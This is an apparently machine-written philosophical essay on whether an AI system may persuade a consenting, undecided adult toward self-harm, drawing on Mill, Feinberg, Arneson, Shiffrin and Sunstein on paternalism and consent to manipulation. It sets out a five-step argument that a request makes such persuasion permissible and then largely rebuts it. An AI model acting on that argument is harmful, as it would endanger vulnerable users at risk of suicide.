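# When a user asks an AI system to persuade them toward self-harm: consent, paternalism and capacity

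## The request, and the argument that asking makes it permissible

Requested persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind or will because that person asked for it. People have always asked friends, coaches and doctors to persuade them, and they now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these requests are harmless. The hard case is an adult who asks an AI system to talk them into harming themselves, and who may add that it is their life and their choice.

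A reader in danger can call the local emergency number or a crisis line. In the United States, people can call or text the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline at 988.

ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held, it would mean roughly 1.35 million people a week, though OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially. The figure does not show how many of these people ask for persuasion, but it suggests that even a rare kind of request will occur. The user may also make that request to no one except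 the AI system. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

Developers have committed both to respecting users' choices and to protecting them from harm, and these commitments conflict when a user asks to be persuaded toward self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists both empowering users and preventing serious harm to users or others among the company's aims. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models from a written specification of good conduct, includes a specification under which a model should treat users as intelligent adults, make risks clear and then respect their choice. The same passage rules out assistance with "genuinely harmful conduct" but does not specify whether that covers conduct that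 harms only the user. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models answer vulnerable people, describes a dilemma in which granting a request may enable harm, while overriding it undermines autonomy and erodes trust. According to the paper, existing training methods treat this as a choice between safety and autonomy and leave intermediate responses mostly unspecified.

### What the person asks for

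Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, including suicide. The person making the request is an adult, so the special protection that law and morality give to children does not settle the matter. They have not yet decided to harm themselves, and they want the system to persuade them to do it.

The person's indecision matters a great deal because they have no settled choice for others to leave alone. They are asking someone else to help produce one, whereas a person who has decided and wants others to keep out of it is asking for non-interference.

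The user usually doesn't specify how the system should persuade them. The system could use rational persuasion, offering reasons the person can weigh and reject. Or it could use manipulation, a form of influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives examples that include nagging, inducing guilt, heightening a fear and making people doubt their own judgment. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition of manipulation.

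Some similar requests need different answers. A person who asks what research shows about suicide, or what happens on a call to a crisis line, wants facts and will decide for themselves. Requests for information about means of self-harm raise a separate safety problem, with or without persuasion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists consent as one factor in weighing harm and gives the example of a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. Extending that example from information to persuasion would require a further argument.

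A philosophy student who asks for both sides of the debate on whether suicide can ever be rational wants to understand a dispute, and a good answer leaves them better able to judge it. Asking for a one-sided persuasive essay is closer to the request considered here. Anthropic classes such an essay as a "performative assertion", meaning that both parties know the words do not express the writer's own view, so writing it is not lying. Whether to help at all is a separate question, which depends on Anthropic's principles about harm. One of its examples of help that might be unacceptable is assisting someone who is trying to manipulate another person into self-harm, though in this request the person asking is also the person to be manipulated.

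Fiction is different again, because a novelist's despairing character is invented and the words are for readers. Anthropic places great value on creative work about dark themes, but warns that some people use it as a shield. Finally, a person may ask for help resisting an urge to self-harm. This is also requested persuasion about the person's own body and life, but its purpose is to prevent self-harm. An objection to the original request therefore cannot be an objection to requested persuasion as such.

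The wording alone does not always show which request a person is making. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, which may have appeared in a separate conversation. A request for a story can also turn into a request for persuasion halfway through.

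### Three cases

It helps to compare the request with two others that have the same form.

A smoker has resolved to quit, keeps failing, and asks an AI system to manipulate them into quitting by exaggerating, nagging and playing on guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The manipulation seems to support her autonomy, but it would have been better if the friend had found another way. The woman never asked to be manipulated, whereas the smoker did, so if consent ever removes the wrong in manipulation, it should do so for the smoker.

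A climber is undecided about a legal but very dangerous climb and asks the system to talk them into it. Anthropic's guidance on dangerous activities of this sort is that Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision belongs to the person. The climber, however, is asking the system to push that decision one way. Still, the climber accepts the danger for the sake of something they value and hopes to survive, so a friend could sincerely offer reasons in favour.

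In the remaining case, a person is undecided about self-harm and asks the system to talk them into it. This person has consented, like the smoker, and is undecided, like the climber. But they have made no earlier resolution that the persuasion would support, and injury is the goal, whereas for the climber it is only a risk. Suicide is also irreversible. Anyone who defends the request has to explain why these differences do not matter, while those who reject it have to say which of them does, and whether the same objection also applies to encouraging the climber.

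### The argument in five steps

The case for permissibility runs as follows.

1. What concerns only oneself is one's own to decide. (See *Soft and hard paternalism, and whether declining to persuade is either*.)
2. Consent removes the wrong in being influenced. (See *Whether a person can consent to being manipulated*.)
3. The user has asked. (See *Whose will the request expresses*.)
4. The user has capacity. (See *What decisional capacity is, and how suicidal thinking affects it* and *How far a conversation can show capacity*.)
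5. So the system may persuade. (See *How the law treats encouragement that was asked for*, *How AI systems persuade, and what their developers tell them to do* and *What a respectful answer contains*.)

Step 1 rests on autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, held that a person's own way of laying out their life is best because it is their own. Paternalism, the opposing idea, means acting against or in place of a person's own choice for that person's good. Hard paternalists think others may sometimes override even a voluntary and informed choice for the chooser's good. Soft paternalists, among them Joel Feinberg, think others may stop a person from harming themselves only if the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or while they find out whether it is. A choice is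 voluntary to the degree that it is free of ignorance, pressure, disorder and passing states of mind.

In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2025), the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues against a general presumption in favour of preventing suicide without the person's consent. Cholbi grants that such prevention can be justified in principle, but raises three empirical objections: experts predict poorly who will attempt suicide, measures that people accept appear to work better than imposed ones, and some imposed measures, such as involuntary hospitalization, can leave a person worse off over a lifetime. Cholbi therefore prefers help that the person agrees to. An argument against forcing help on someone does not show that others may persuade that person to self-harm, so the later steps of the argument have to establish that separately.

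Step 1 also applies only to choices that affect no one but the person making them. A suicide affects family and friends too, so a defender has to explain how the choice is purely personal. The specification in *SIGMA* defers to users partly because they must live with the consequences of their decisions. That is a good reason to defer to the climber, but it fits suicide badly because other people live with the consequences.

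Step 2 depends on consent, which is permission that releases another person from a duty they owe to the person giving it. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, gives two examples in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A guest who takes home an ornament does no wrong if the owner offered it as a gift, and a surgeon who performs a risky experimental operation seems to do no wrong if the patient asked for it. Threats invalidate the permission in both cases. By analogy, a user who freely asks to be manipulated would release the system, or the company behind it, from the duty not to manipulate them.

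The analogy has some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism says that any sensible view must distinguish good done to people at their request from good forced on them. But this distinction concerns good, and step 2 has to hold for harm. Anthropic accepts that a request changes how one should judge an act. It says that a financial adviser who makes bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who makes them on the client's instructions, though both may have behaved wrongly in some sense. On that view a request only lessens the wrong, whereas step 2 is the claim that consent removes it.

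Manipulation poses a further difficulty for the argument. Anthropic defines deception partly by the absence of consent, as creating false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood. It defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass rational agency, and this definition does not mention consent. Medical ethicists also widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. Step 2 therefore uses consent to permit a kind of influence that would have invalidated the consent if the AI had used it before the user agreed.

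Step 3 is true in the sense that the user did send the request. But a user can easily type that the choice is theirs, and Anthropic calls it a difficult question how much weight such appeals to autonomy should carry. The request may also express only part of what the person wants. An ambivalent person wants both to live and to die, and can send a message that expresses only one of those wishes.

Step 4 concerns decisional capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It is not a general measure of intelligence or sanity. Clinicians have tests for capacity, but an AI system ordinarily starts by presuming it. Anthropic tells Claude to treat a user, absent other signs, as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public. This presumption works well when someone wants help with a tax form, but the five-step argument requires that the user actually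 have capacity. If the user lacks it, the conclusion does not follow, however reasonable the presumption was.

Even if every premise held, step 5 would establish only that the system *may* persuade the user. A surgeon may still decline to operate on a patient who has signed a consent form. To show that an AI system must persuade, or that it wrongs the user by declining, a defender of the argument would also have to claim that declining is itself a form of paternalism.

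### Whose autonomy counts

Both sides appeal to respect for the user's autonomy, but they often have different people in mind, or the same person at different times. There are at least four candidates for the person whose autonomy should be respected.

- The user who asks. This is the person actually in the conversation, and the argument takes their word as final. Yet a request can conflict with the values of the very person who makes it. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, separates judgments that are mistaken by a standard within a person's own point of view, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from judgments that are mistaken only by a standard wholly outside it. A critic who uses the internal standard is not imposing foreign values on anyone, though it is hard for an outsider to know what a person's ideal self would want.

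- The user as persuasion would leave them. If the persuasion worked, this person would agree with it, which makes their agreement poor evidence. Pettigrew argues that consent can weaken when unjust social pressure has shaped the preference behind it, and that the mechanism matters. A patient who grew up hearing only that unproductive lives are worthless lacked other ways of thinking, so their consent to risky surgery is less than fully effective. By contrast, a person whom others pressed into parenthood may come to value it through close attention to the child, and can then fully consent to having another. A user who asks for persuasion has invited the pressure, which is not Pettigrew's case. But a system that argues one side only would create a similar shortage of alternatives.

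- The user later on. The smoker's later self will probably be grateful. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery because that one free choice would end their freedom, and the same reasoning gives weight to the choices that a suicidal person could still make in the years ahead. Suicide removes this candidate altogether. Self-harm that is not fatal leaves a later self who has to live with the injury.

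- The speaker who is asked. A friend could refuse this request whatever the asker had consented to, since consent lifts a duty from the friend and does not impose one. Whether an AI system has any autonomy of its own is an open question, but the people who train it certainly do, and they decide what it will say. Anthropic wants Claude, when it declines a task, to be open about declining and to act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

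## Soft and hard paternalism, and whether declining to persuade is either

Step 1 of the argument is that people are entitled to decide matters that concern only themselves. Philosophers have mostly discussed this claim as a limit on when the state, or anyone else, may use force to stop adults from harming themselves. Someone who declines to persuade uses no force, so step 1 could be true and still be irrelevant to a refusal.

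### Mill's argument and his exceptions

The claim goes back to Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people do not have to answer to society for actions that affect no one's interests but their own. His argument is partly practical. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that they find what they chose desirable or at least bearable, and people generally do best when they can pursue their good in their own way. Kalle Grill's encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (2012) lists further reasons Mill gave. Making one's own choices develops one's character, and different people's "experiments in living" show everyone else what is possible.

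These reasons apply only weakly to the person who asks for persuasion toward self-harm. That person is undecided, so they have not yet made a choice that could be evidence of what they want, and suicide would end the development that Mill valued. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose reply Grill summarizes, thought Mill too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests. Hart pointed out that people can overlook consequences, act on passing desires or inner compulsion, and be subtly manipulated by others. A system that agreed to manipulate the user would add manipulation to whatever was already affecting them.

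Mill's best-known exception concerns a person about to walk onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. Anyone may seize them and turn them back, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and they do not desire to fall. If there is time for a warning and the harm is not certain, Mill thinks others should warn the person and then let them judge whether the risk is worth it. He does not extend this freedom to children, people who are delirious, or anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly.

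The climber fits this rule well, but the person asking about self-harm does not, because injury is their aim and not just a danger they accept. Acute distress may also be the kind of absorption that Mill had in mind.

Mill's other exception is the contract into slavery, which the law treats as void. He objects partly because the choice ends the person's freedom. He also argues that when people stay in a situation voluntarily, we can presume it suits them, but we can't presume this of a slave, who cannot leave. Similarly, a person who dies by suicide can never show that they would still have chosen it a year later. The analogy is imperfect, since a slave lives on under someone else's power. In Mill's remedy, the law refuses to help enforce the contract, which is closer to declining a request than to using force.

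### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Joel Feinberg turned these exceptions into a general test of whether a choice is voluntary enough to count as the person's own. *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* reprints his 1971 essay, parts of which he reused in *Harm to Self*, the third volume of his work on the moral limits of criminal law.

Compulsion, misinformation, excitement, impulsiveness, clouded judgment and impaired or immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Most choices, harmful or not, fall somewhere between fully voluntary and completely involuntary. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that in Feinberg's *Harm to Self*, a fully voluntary choice is also supposed to represent the person's stable values and desires. Feinberg writes that a person's choices, to the extent that they are not voluntary, are "just as alien to him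 as the choices of someone else". Soft paternalists can therefore reconcile interference with respect for autonomy, because they think they are protecting the person from a choice that is not really that person's own.

Feinberg also distinguishes people who risk harm in pursuit of another goal from people who seek the harm itself. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve the goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a less risky way to achieve it. The climber can weigh all five. For someone who wants to be injured, the harm is the goal, so there is nothing separate to weigh it against. A defender of the request might reply that the person really wants relief from suffering. In that case, the most important consideration is whether there are less risky ways to get relief. There may be, and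 a one-sided persuader would leave them out.

An unreasonable risk can still be voluntary. Feinberg thinks that many normal, rational people choose to smoke, and that the state may confront them with the medical facts but may not forbid them to smoke. He treats choices that aim at injury differently, using the example of a patient who asks a doctor for something the doctor believes will harm him. If the patient disputes the medical facts, the state may back the doctor because the patient would be acting in ignorance. If the patient accepts the facts and says he wants the harm, Feinberg still presumes that the choice is not fully voluntary, because the great majority of choices to injure oneself for its own sake are not. The state must stop interfering if no one finds further evidence of illness, severe depression or agitation and the patient convinces an objective panel, but Feinberg thinks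 this is unlikely to happen.

Even Feinberg, a leading opponent of hard paternalism, presumes that a wish to die by suicide is nonvoluntary and that acting on it would harm others, though he allows that evidence can sometimes show otherwise.

Arneson reports that in *Harm to Self*, how voluntary a choice must be depends on how large and how irreversible the harm would be. Grill says we may require a higher degree of voluntariness for giving up one's life than for giving blood. Someone wrongly held back from a voluntary choice loses time and has a real grievance, but if others stand aside from a choice that came from a passing state of mind, a permanent injury cannot be put right. Avoiding this second mistake becomes more important as the harm becomes graver and more lasting. In the case of death, Grill suggests, the requirement may be so strict that no one could ever be sure in practice that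 a person had met it.

Feinberg also lets others intervene temporarily, because an onlooker usually cannot tell how voluntary a choice is, and a short delay leaves time to find out. The inquiry should judge only whether the choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise, and the standard of evidence has to be stricter where the presumption against voluntariness is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a justification based on agreement. People know they are liable to depression, so they might all agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide, to find out whether they are depressed and to try to treat it.

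Some critics doubt that a standard that rises with the harm is still soft paternalism. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, cites the philosopher Dan Brock's objection that Feinberg's theory weighs a person's autonomy against their good. A soft paternalist can answer that the size of the harm affects only how sure others must be that the choice is the person's own, and that once they are sure, the person decides. But Feinberg did not keep strictly to this view. In *Harm to Self*, Pope notes, he called personal autonomy a "moral trump card". By the final volume, in 1988, he had conceded that a person's own good is always some reason to interfere, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy.

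### The hard paternalists' replies

Hard paternalists agree that voluntariness matters but deny that it settles whether interference is justified. Arneson notes that interferences vary greatly in size. A seat belt law limits self-determination only slightly, far less than a religious government that dictates every important choice. When the interference is slight and a person stands to lose something enormous, Arneson regards it as "fanaticism" to insist on the right to self-determination.

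Arneson's main counterexample is Tom, an imaginary young man he calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost out on a job, or a partner has left him, and he wants to die. Arneson stipulates that Tom is not mentally ill, is not mistaken about any fact, and knows that he will get over it if he lives. On Feinberg's view, if Tom's choice is voluntary enough, he has a moral right to act on it, and the criminal law must not intervene. Arneson thinks a theory with this result is badly wrong.

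Nobody talking to a distressed stranger could know that all these stipulations held. A soft paternalist would intervene to find out, and might never get further than that. The example is therefore more a test of the principle than a guide to practice. It is a fair test, because Feinberg himself discussed a similar case and did not try to avoid the problem by calling the choice nonvoluntary.

Arneson also argues that soft paternalists face objections from two sides. A nation's right to govern itself includes the right to govern itself badly and on the basis of false beliefs, so soft paternalists need to explain why a person's right to govern their own life protects only choices that are voluntary enough. Some people are impulsive by character and proud of it. Soft paternalists cannot object that impulsive choices turn out badly, because they also protect voluntary choices that turn out badly.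 They have to say that it matters enormously whether a choice is just voluntary enough or falls just short, even when the two choices are almost alike.

Another argument appeals to fairness. Some people, through no fault of their own, are worse than others at making choices that serve their interests. Strict respect for voluntary choice harms only these people, who are often badly off already.

Arneson himself thinks people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others, and hold their lives somewhat as a steward holds land. He allows that the duty fades in extreme old age or grave illness. This view is less convincing than his criticism of Feinberg, because someone would have to judge when a life still offers enough for the duty to apply, and outsiders can badly misjudge the lives of people who are ill or disabled. Appealing to such a duty would also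 be a poor way to respond to a person in crisis, who may already feel that they are failing others.

Pope defends a more cautious version, under which hard paternalism is justified only if seven conditions hold. There must be strong evidence for each of the other six, which are:

- The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
- The person has little autonomy at stake in the conduct, or has a lot at stake but irrationally.
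- No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative is available.
- The interference is very likely to work.
- It prevents more harm than it causes.
- It restricts the person no more than necessary.

If Michael Cholbi's empirical objections to imposed suicide prevention are right, some interventions will fail the conditions on effectiveness and the balance of harm, so a hard paternalist can oppose those interventions too.

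### Correcting people by their own values

Both sides rely on the line between voluntary and nonvoluntary choices, which may not be clear. Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, examines Feinberg's version and several others and concludes that the distinction is crucial to most antipaternalist views but "surprisingly difficult to draw" in a satisfying way. One difficulty is that philosophers look for different defects in a choice. As Ben-Moshe notes, Hanna shows that some focus on voluntariness and others on instrumental rationality, meaning how well a person's choices serve their own ends. A calm, informed choice could be voluntary and still serve the person's ends badly.

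Grill also points out that people tend to assume a very self-destructive act must be involuntary. If they still assume this after looking closely at the person's state of mind and circumstances, and their only evidence is that the result is bad, they are imposing their own idea of what is reasonable. Grill says this may sometimes be permissible, but it is certainly paternalistic. Soft paternalists therefore risk gradually coming to count a choice as involuntary just because they would choose differently.

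Ben-Moshe's distinction between internal and external paternalism partly avoids this difficulty, because it depends on whose values a choice conflicts with rather than on how the person made it. In his main example, Mr. R., a married father of three, is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days later he asks his doctors to stop the treatment that keeps him alive. He has full decisional capacity, but two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can therefore appeal to Mr. R.'s own long-held values, whereas a doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion because society thinks the patient's religion mistaken is relying on other people's values.

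Ben-Moshe then asks whether the person could come to accept the correction. On his account, paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard comes from the person's own values and the person could recognize its authority by thinking things through. It is harder to justify when the person could accept the correction only after something like a conversion. Ben-Moshe argues that this kind of paternalism counts as soft, even for an informed and competent person like Mr. R., because it protects people from choices that are not fully their own.

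Ben-Moshe acknowledges that the approach has limits. Evidence about a person's settled values comes mostly from their past, and values can change. A paternalist may also mistake their own values for the other person's "true self". If Mr. R. does not change his mind after long discussion, his doctors should concede that he means it. Ben-Moshe also wants anyone who acts this way in medicine to know the patient well, or rely on people who do, and to keep deliberating with the patient. An AI system that meets a user for the first time has little basis for claiming such knowledge, but it can ask what the person has valued in the past.

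### What the views imply for the two cases

Mill would have others warn the climber and do nothing more. Feinberg would check that the climber is informed and calm, and would then allow the climb even if the risk seemed foolish. Arneson supports making people wear bright clothing in the woods during hunting season, even if those who refused would be taking the risk voluntarily, so he could accept a ban on a climb that offered little and killed many. Ben-Moshe would say that stopping someone who has always lived for mountains imposes outside values, but that someone who recently resolved to give up dangerous routes has given others an internal reason to object.

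Feinberg presumes that a person's wish to harm themselves is not voluntary and lets others intervene while they find out whether it is. Arneson would allow intervention in many cases even if the wish proved voluntary. Ben-Moshe would look at what the person has valued at other times. These views disagree only about fully voluntary choices, and an undecided person has not made one. Preventing an injury while someone is unsure whether they want to live or die therefore does not override any decision they have made.

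### Whether declining is paternalism

Declining a request is different from stopping someone from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good. The definition covers omissions, so a refusal can be paternalistic even if it is not an action. A system that declines to persuade someone toward self-harm does so without their consent and probably for their good. The remaining question is whether it interferes with their liberty or autonomy.

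It is hard to see how declining to persuade a user interferes with their liberty or autonomy. If liberty is the range of options open to a person, the user has the same options after the refusal as before. If autonomy is self-determination, the user still decides. Grill argues that any account of interference has to assume an area under a person's legitimate control, because people also have wishes about matters that are not theirs to settle. What another speaker argues for is one of those matters, so nobody has a claim to be persuaded.

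Withholding information can be paternalistic if the person has a right to it, as a patient has a right to their own diagnosis. But that right does not entitle the patient to hear someone argue for one response to the diagnosis. Refusing a request can also be interference, as it would be in the case of Mr. R., because his doctors would go on treating his body against his will. An AI system that declines to argue for self-harm does nothing to the user's body. Contacting other people against the user's wishes would be a separate act that needed its own justification.

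This account seems to miss some cases, however. The Stanford entry describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves money to another child to manage on the first child's behalf. The first child has no legal claim to the money, and the father does not seem to have interfered with that child's liberty, but many people would still call him paternalistic. The philosopher Jonathan Quong, whom Ben-Moshe cites, argues that paternalism need not limit anyone's liberty at all.

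Seana Shiffrin explains such cases by their motive. One of her conditions for paternalism, as Ben-Moshe reports it, is that the paternalist substitutes their own judgment or agency for the other person's. On this view, withholding help can be paternalistic if it rests on distrust of the other's judgment. Suppose a woman asks her brother for a loan to open a café. She has nothing to resent if he refuses because he needs the money, but he insults her if he refuses because he thinks she can't run a business, even though she had no claim to the loan in either case.

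On Shiffrin's account, whether declining to persuade is paternalistic depends on the reason for declining. A friend asked for persuasion toward self-harm might decline because they don't believe the case for it, or because they won't take part in hurting the asker. In either case, the friend is deciding only what they themselves will do, not substituting their judgment for the asker's. A friend who declines because they think the asker can't be trusted to hear the argument is being paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense, and so is a developer whose only reason is that its users are too fragile to judge arguments for themselves.

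Even then, the third friend replaces little of the person's judgment. The person asked to be persuaded because they have not decided whether to harm themselves. They have judged only that persuasion would be good for them. Refusing out of distrust sets that judgment aside but leaves the decision about self-harm as it was.

Shiffrin's account explains the café case better than the Stanford definition does, but calling a refusal paternalistic in this sense doesn't show that it is wrong. If every refusal that doubts another person's judgment is paternalistic, then so is a friend's refusal to buy another round for someone who is drunk, which most people would call considerate. Grill argues similarly that it is not generally wrong to think oneself better placed than another person in some particular respect, and that any insult in benevolent interference would have to be very large to outweigh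 preventing a grave harm. Feinberg's comparison of mistakes also applies, because a person whom others wrongly refuse to persuade loses very little and can still make up their own mind.

On the Stanford definition, then, declining to persuade is not paternalism. On Shiffrin's account it sometimes is, but in a mild form that even a soft paternalist could accept while it is doubtful that the person's wish is voluntary. Step 1 may protect the user from force, but it does not entitle them to an advocate. Shiffrin's account still constrains how one declines, since a refusal that expresses contempt for the user's judgment gives them reason to resent it.

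### The speaker's reasons

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that if people are free to do something even when it harms them, others may advise them to do it. A defender of the five-step argument could cite this in support of step 5, but Mill is discussing what society may forbid speakers to say. People who are free to give advice are also free to withhold it, and Mill counts dissuasion and keeping one's distance among the proper responses to conduct one dislikes.

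Mill was also less sure about advisers who profit from the conduct they promote, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He saw considerable force in the case for shielding people from persuaders who cannot be impartial, but he would not say whether it justified punishing the keeper when the gambler goes free. An AI company's position differs somewhat, because it earns money from use of its product and not from self-harm. But if it let the product argue for self-harm to keep a paying customer, it would have a financial interest in giving the answer the customer asked for, and Mill's doubt would apply to it.

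A human speaker can refuse for at least two reasons that have nothing to do with the asker's competence. One is conscience, because complying would require the speaker to argue sincerely for something they reject, or pretend to. The other is complicity, because if the persuasion worked, the speaker would have helped bring about the injury and would share responsibility for it, even though the other person had asked. The asker's consent may remove their own complaint against the speaker, but the speaker would still have contributed to the injury, and the asker's family and friends, who never consented, could still object.

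It is unclear whether these reasons carry over to an AI system. Conscience requires convictions that one would betray by complying, and whether any AI system has convictions is unsettled. Anthropic's phrase "transparent conscientious objector" describes how the company wants Claude to behave when it declines, but does not establish that Claude has a conscience.

Complicity fits the developer better. People at the company decide how to train the system, can foresee that some users will make this request, and could prevent the system from granting it. The developer is also more involved than the maker of a word processor, who arguably bears no blame for a customer's cruel letter, because the developer's own system composes the argument for a particular person who has said what it is for. That is much closer to writing the letter than to selling the software. The developer's employees may also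 have conscientious objections to building such a system.

Refusing to persuade a user toward self-harm wrongs no one, even if companies have no conscience and software cannot be complicit, because the user has no claim to be persuaded. Reasons of conscience have to be weighty when the other person has a claim, for example when the only doctor in a district objects to a treatment patients are entitled to. Here, reasons of conscience explain why a decent speaker would want to refuse, but the speaker's right to refuse does not depend on them.

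### When one provider serves almost everyone

A last objection draws on the example of the only doctor. If the largest AI providers all adopt the same rule, a user may find no capable system that will do what they ask, whereas someone refused by a friend is free to try someone else.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that sellers should be free because buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. He also objects to rules that make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, such as the Maine Law's prohibition of alcohol, because they infringe the buyer's liberty. A dominant company's refusal to provide a service could have a similar effect on what people can get, even though the company is not a government and does not punish anyone for seeking the service elsewhere.

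Whether that amounts to a restriction depends on what has become hard to get. If the only pharmacist in a town refuses to fill valid prescriptions, residents lose something they have a claim to. If the same pharmacist refuses to talk a customer into self-harm, the customer loses nothing they had a claim to, however far away the next pharmacist is. Market share can make it more serious to deny people what they are owed, but it doesn't give anyone a claim to be persuaded. Size also adds a reason to refuse, because a friend who gives in to such a request persuades one person, while a dominant provider with a policy of granting it would be persuading people it does not know in a great many conversations.

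The objection is stronger against rules that are too broad. Grill points out that policies for large numbers of people don't account for individual preferences and circumstances, so they may limit everyone's liberty for the good of some. Mill disliked limits on the number of beer houses because they inconvenienced everyone to keep some people from drinking too much. A very large provider can decline to argue for self-harm without denying adults anything they are entitled to. Its policy would be harder to defend if it also refused to tell a climber how dangerous a route is, or to discuss the ethics of suicide with a philosophy student.

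## Whether a person can consent to being manipulated

Users are not entitled to an advocate, but a system might still be permitted to persuade those who ask. Step 2 of the argument is that consent removes what would otherwise be wrong with influencing someone. If so, a system does nothing wrong by manipulating a willing user. This is plausible when people want help keeping a resolution, but much less so when they have not made one.

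### What consent changes

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) treat consent as the waiver of a right. A woman who asks a friend to pierce her ears waives her right against that one interference with her body. Her waiver does not permit a stranger to pierce her ears or the friend to cut her hair.

Consent waives a right, so it removes only the objection that an act violates that right. A harmful act is still harmful, and people still have their duties to others. Consent to one act also doesn't extend to another. A user who asks to be manipulated has agreed to have their thinking influenced, but not to be injured, because they haven't yet decided whether to injure themselves.

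Consent also has to be valid. On Bromwich and Millum's account, it is invalid if the person receiving it illegitimately controlled the decision to give it. Deception can do this just as a threat can. If someone gets fifty dollars from an acquaintance by pretending to collect for child refugees, the acquaintance's consent to giving the money isn't valid.

A user who asks for manipulation before any has begun may pass this test, since nobody has controlled the request. But if the manipulation works, someone else will have controlled the user's decision to self-harm. On Feinberg's test, pressure and misinformation make a choice less voluntary even if the user invited them. A defender can argue that the invitation makes the control legitimate, but consent might excuse the system for manipulating the user without making the decision to self-harm the kind of voluntary choice that step 1 protects.

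### Help with keeping a resolution

The best case for step 2 comes from people who ask for help resisting their own impulses. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife that he is trying hard to quit and asks her to use any technique she can think of. He adds that manipulation is "very much on the table" and that he welcomes it.

Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thinks that consent justifies manipulation in a case like this. Manipulation usually fails to respect people's judgment, but here the husband used his own judgment in asking for it. In the psychological terms Sunstein uses, the husband's request came from his slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking, and he wanted help controlling his fast,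 impulsive "System 1" thinking. Concern for the husband's welfare is no objection either, because he has decided that he will be better off, and people usually know their own interests.

Sunstein also quotes the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, who thinks it too crude to say that manipulation infringes autonomy, because it "could be consented to". Wilkinson argues that if someone consented in the right kind of way, the manipulation would be consistent with their autonomy and might even enhance it.

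The classic example of such a request comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, where Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. Sunstein leaves open whether Ulysses was asking to be manipulated. He probably wasn't, since the ropes restrained his body but didn't affect his beliefs.

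Still, Ulysses and the alcoholic both settle on an aim while thinking clearly, foresee an urge that will conflict with it, and recruit someone to help them resist the urge. This also answers the worry about voluntariness, at least in their cases. If a man pays a hypnotist to help him quit smoking and then quits, the result seems to be his own doing, because it carries out a decision he had already made.

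Without an earlier decision of this kind, consent looks much weaker. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin that is almost the reverse of Sunstein's. A recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, openly hoping that she will relapse. If we add that she had asked him to do this on a bad evening, she would have consented as explicitly as Sunstein's alcoholic, but few people would think that her request made his behavior acceptable.

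A defender of step 2 might reasonably answer that her consent was invalid because a craving produced it. But the defender would then be conceding that a request for manipulation is not enough by itself. We also have to know how the request relates to what the person has settled on.

Sunstein considers consensual manipulation unusual and associates it with serious self-control problems. He adds that consent is a weaker justification when it is inferred, and that it may make sense to insist on explicit consent where the inference could be wrong. A user who types "convince me" has not said whether they consent to trickery or pressure.

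### What there is to waive

Whether consent can remove the wrong in manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two objections. The Kantian objection is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare objection is that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. Consent can remove the insult fairly easily, but it is harder to see how it could restore a choice that manipulation has displaced.

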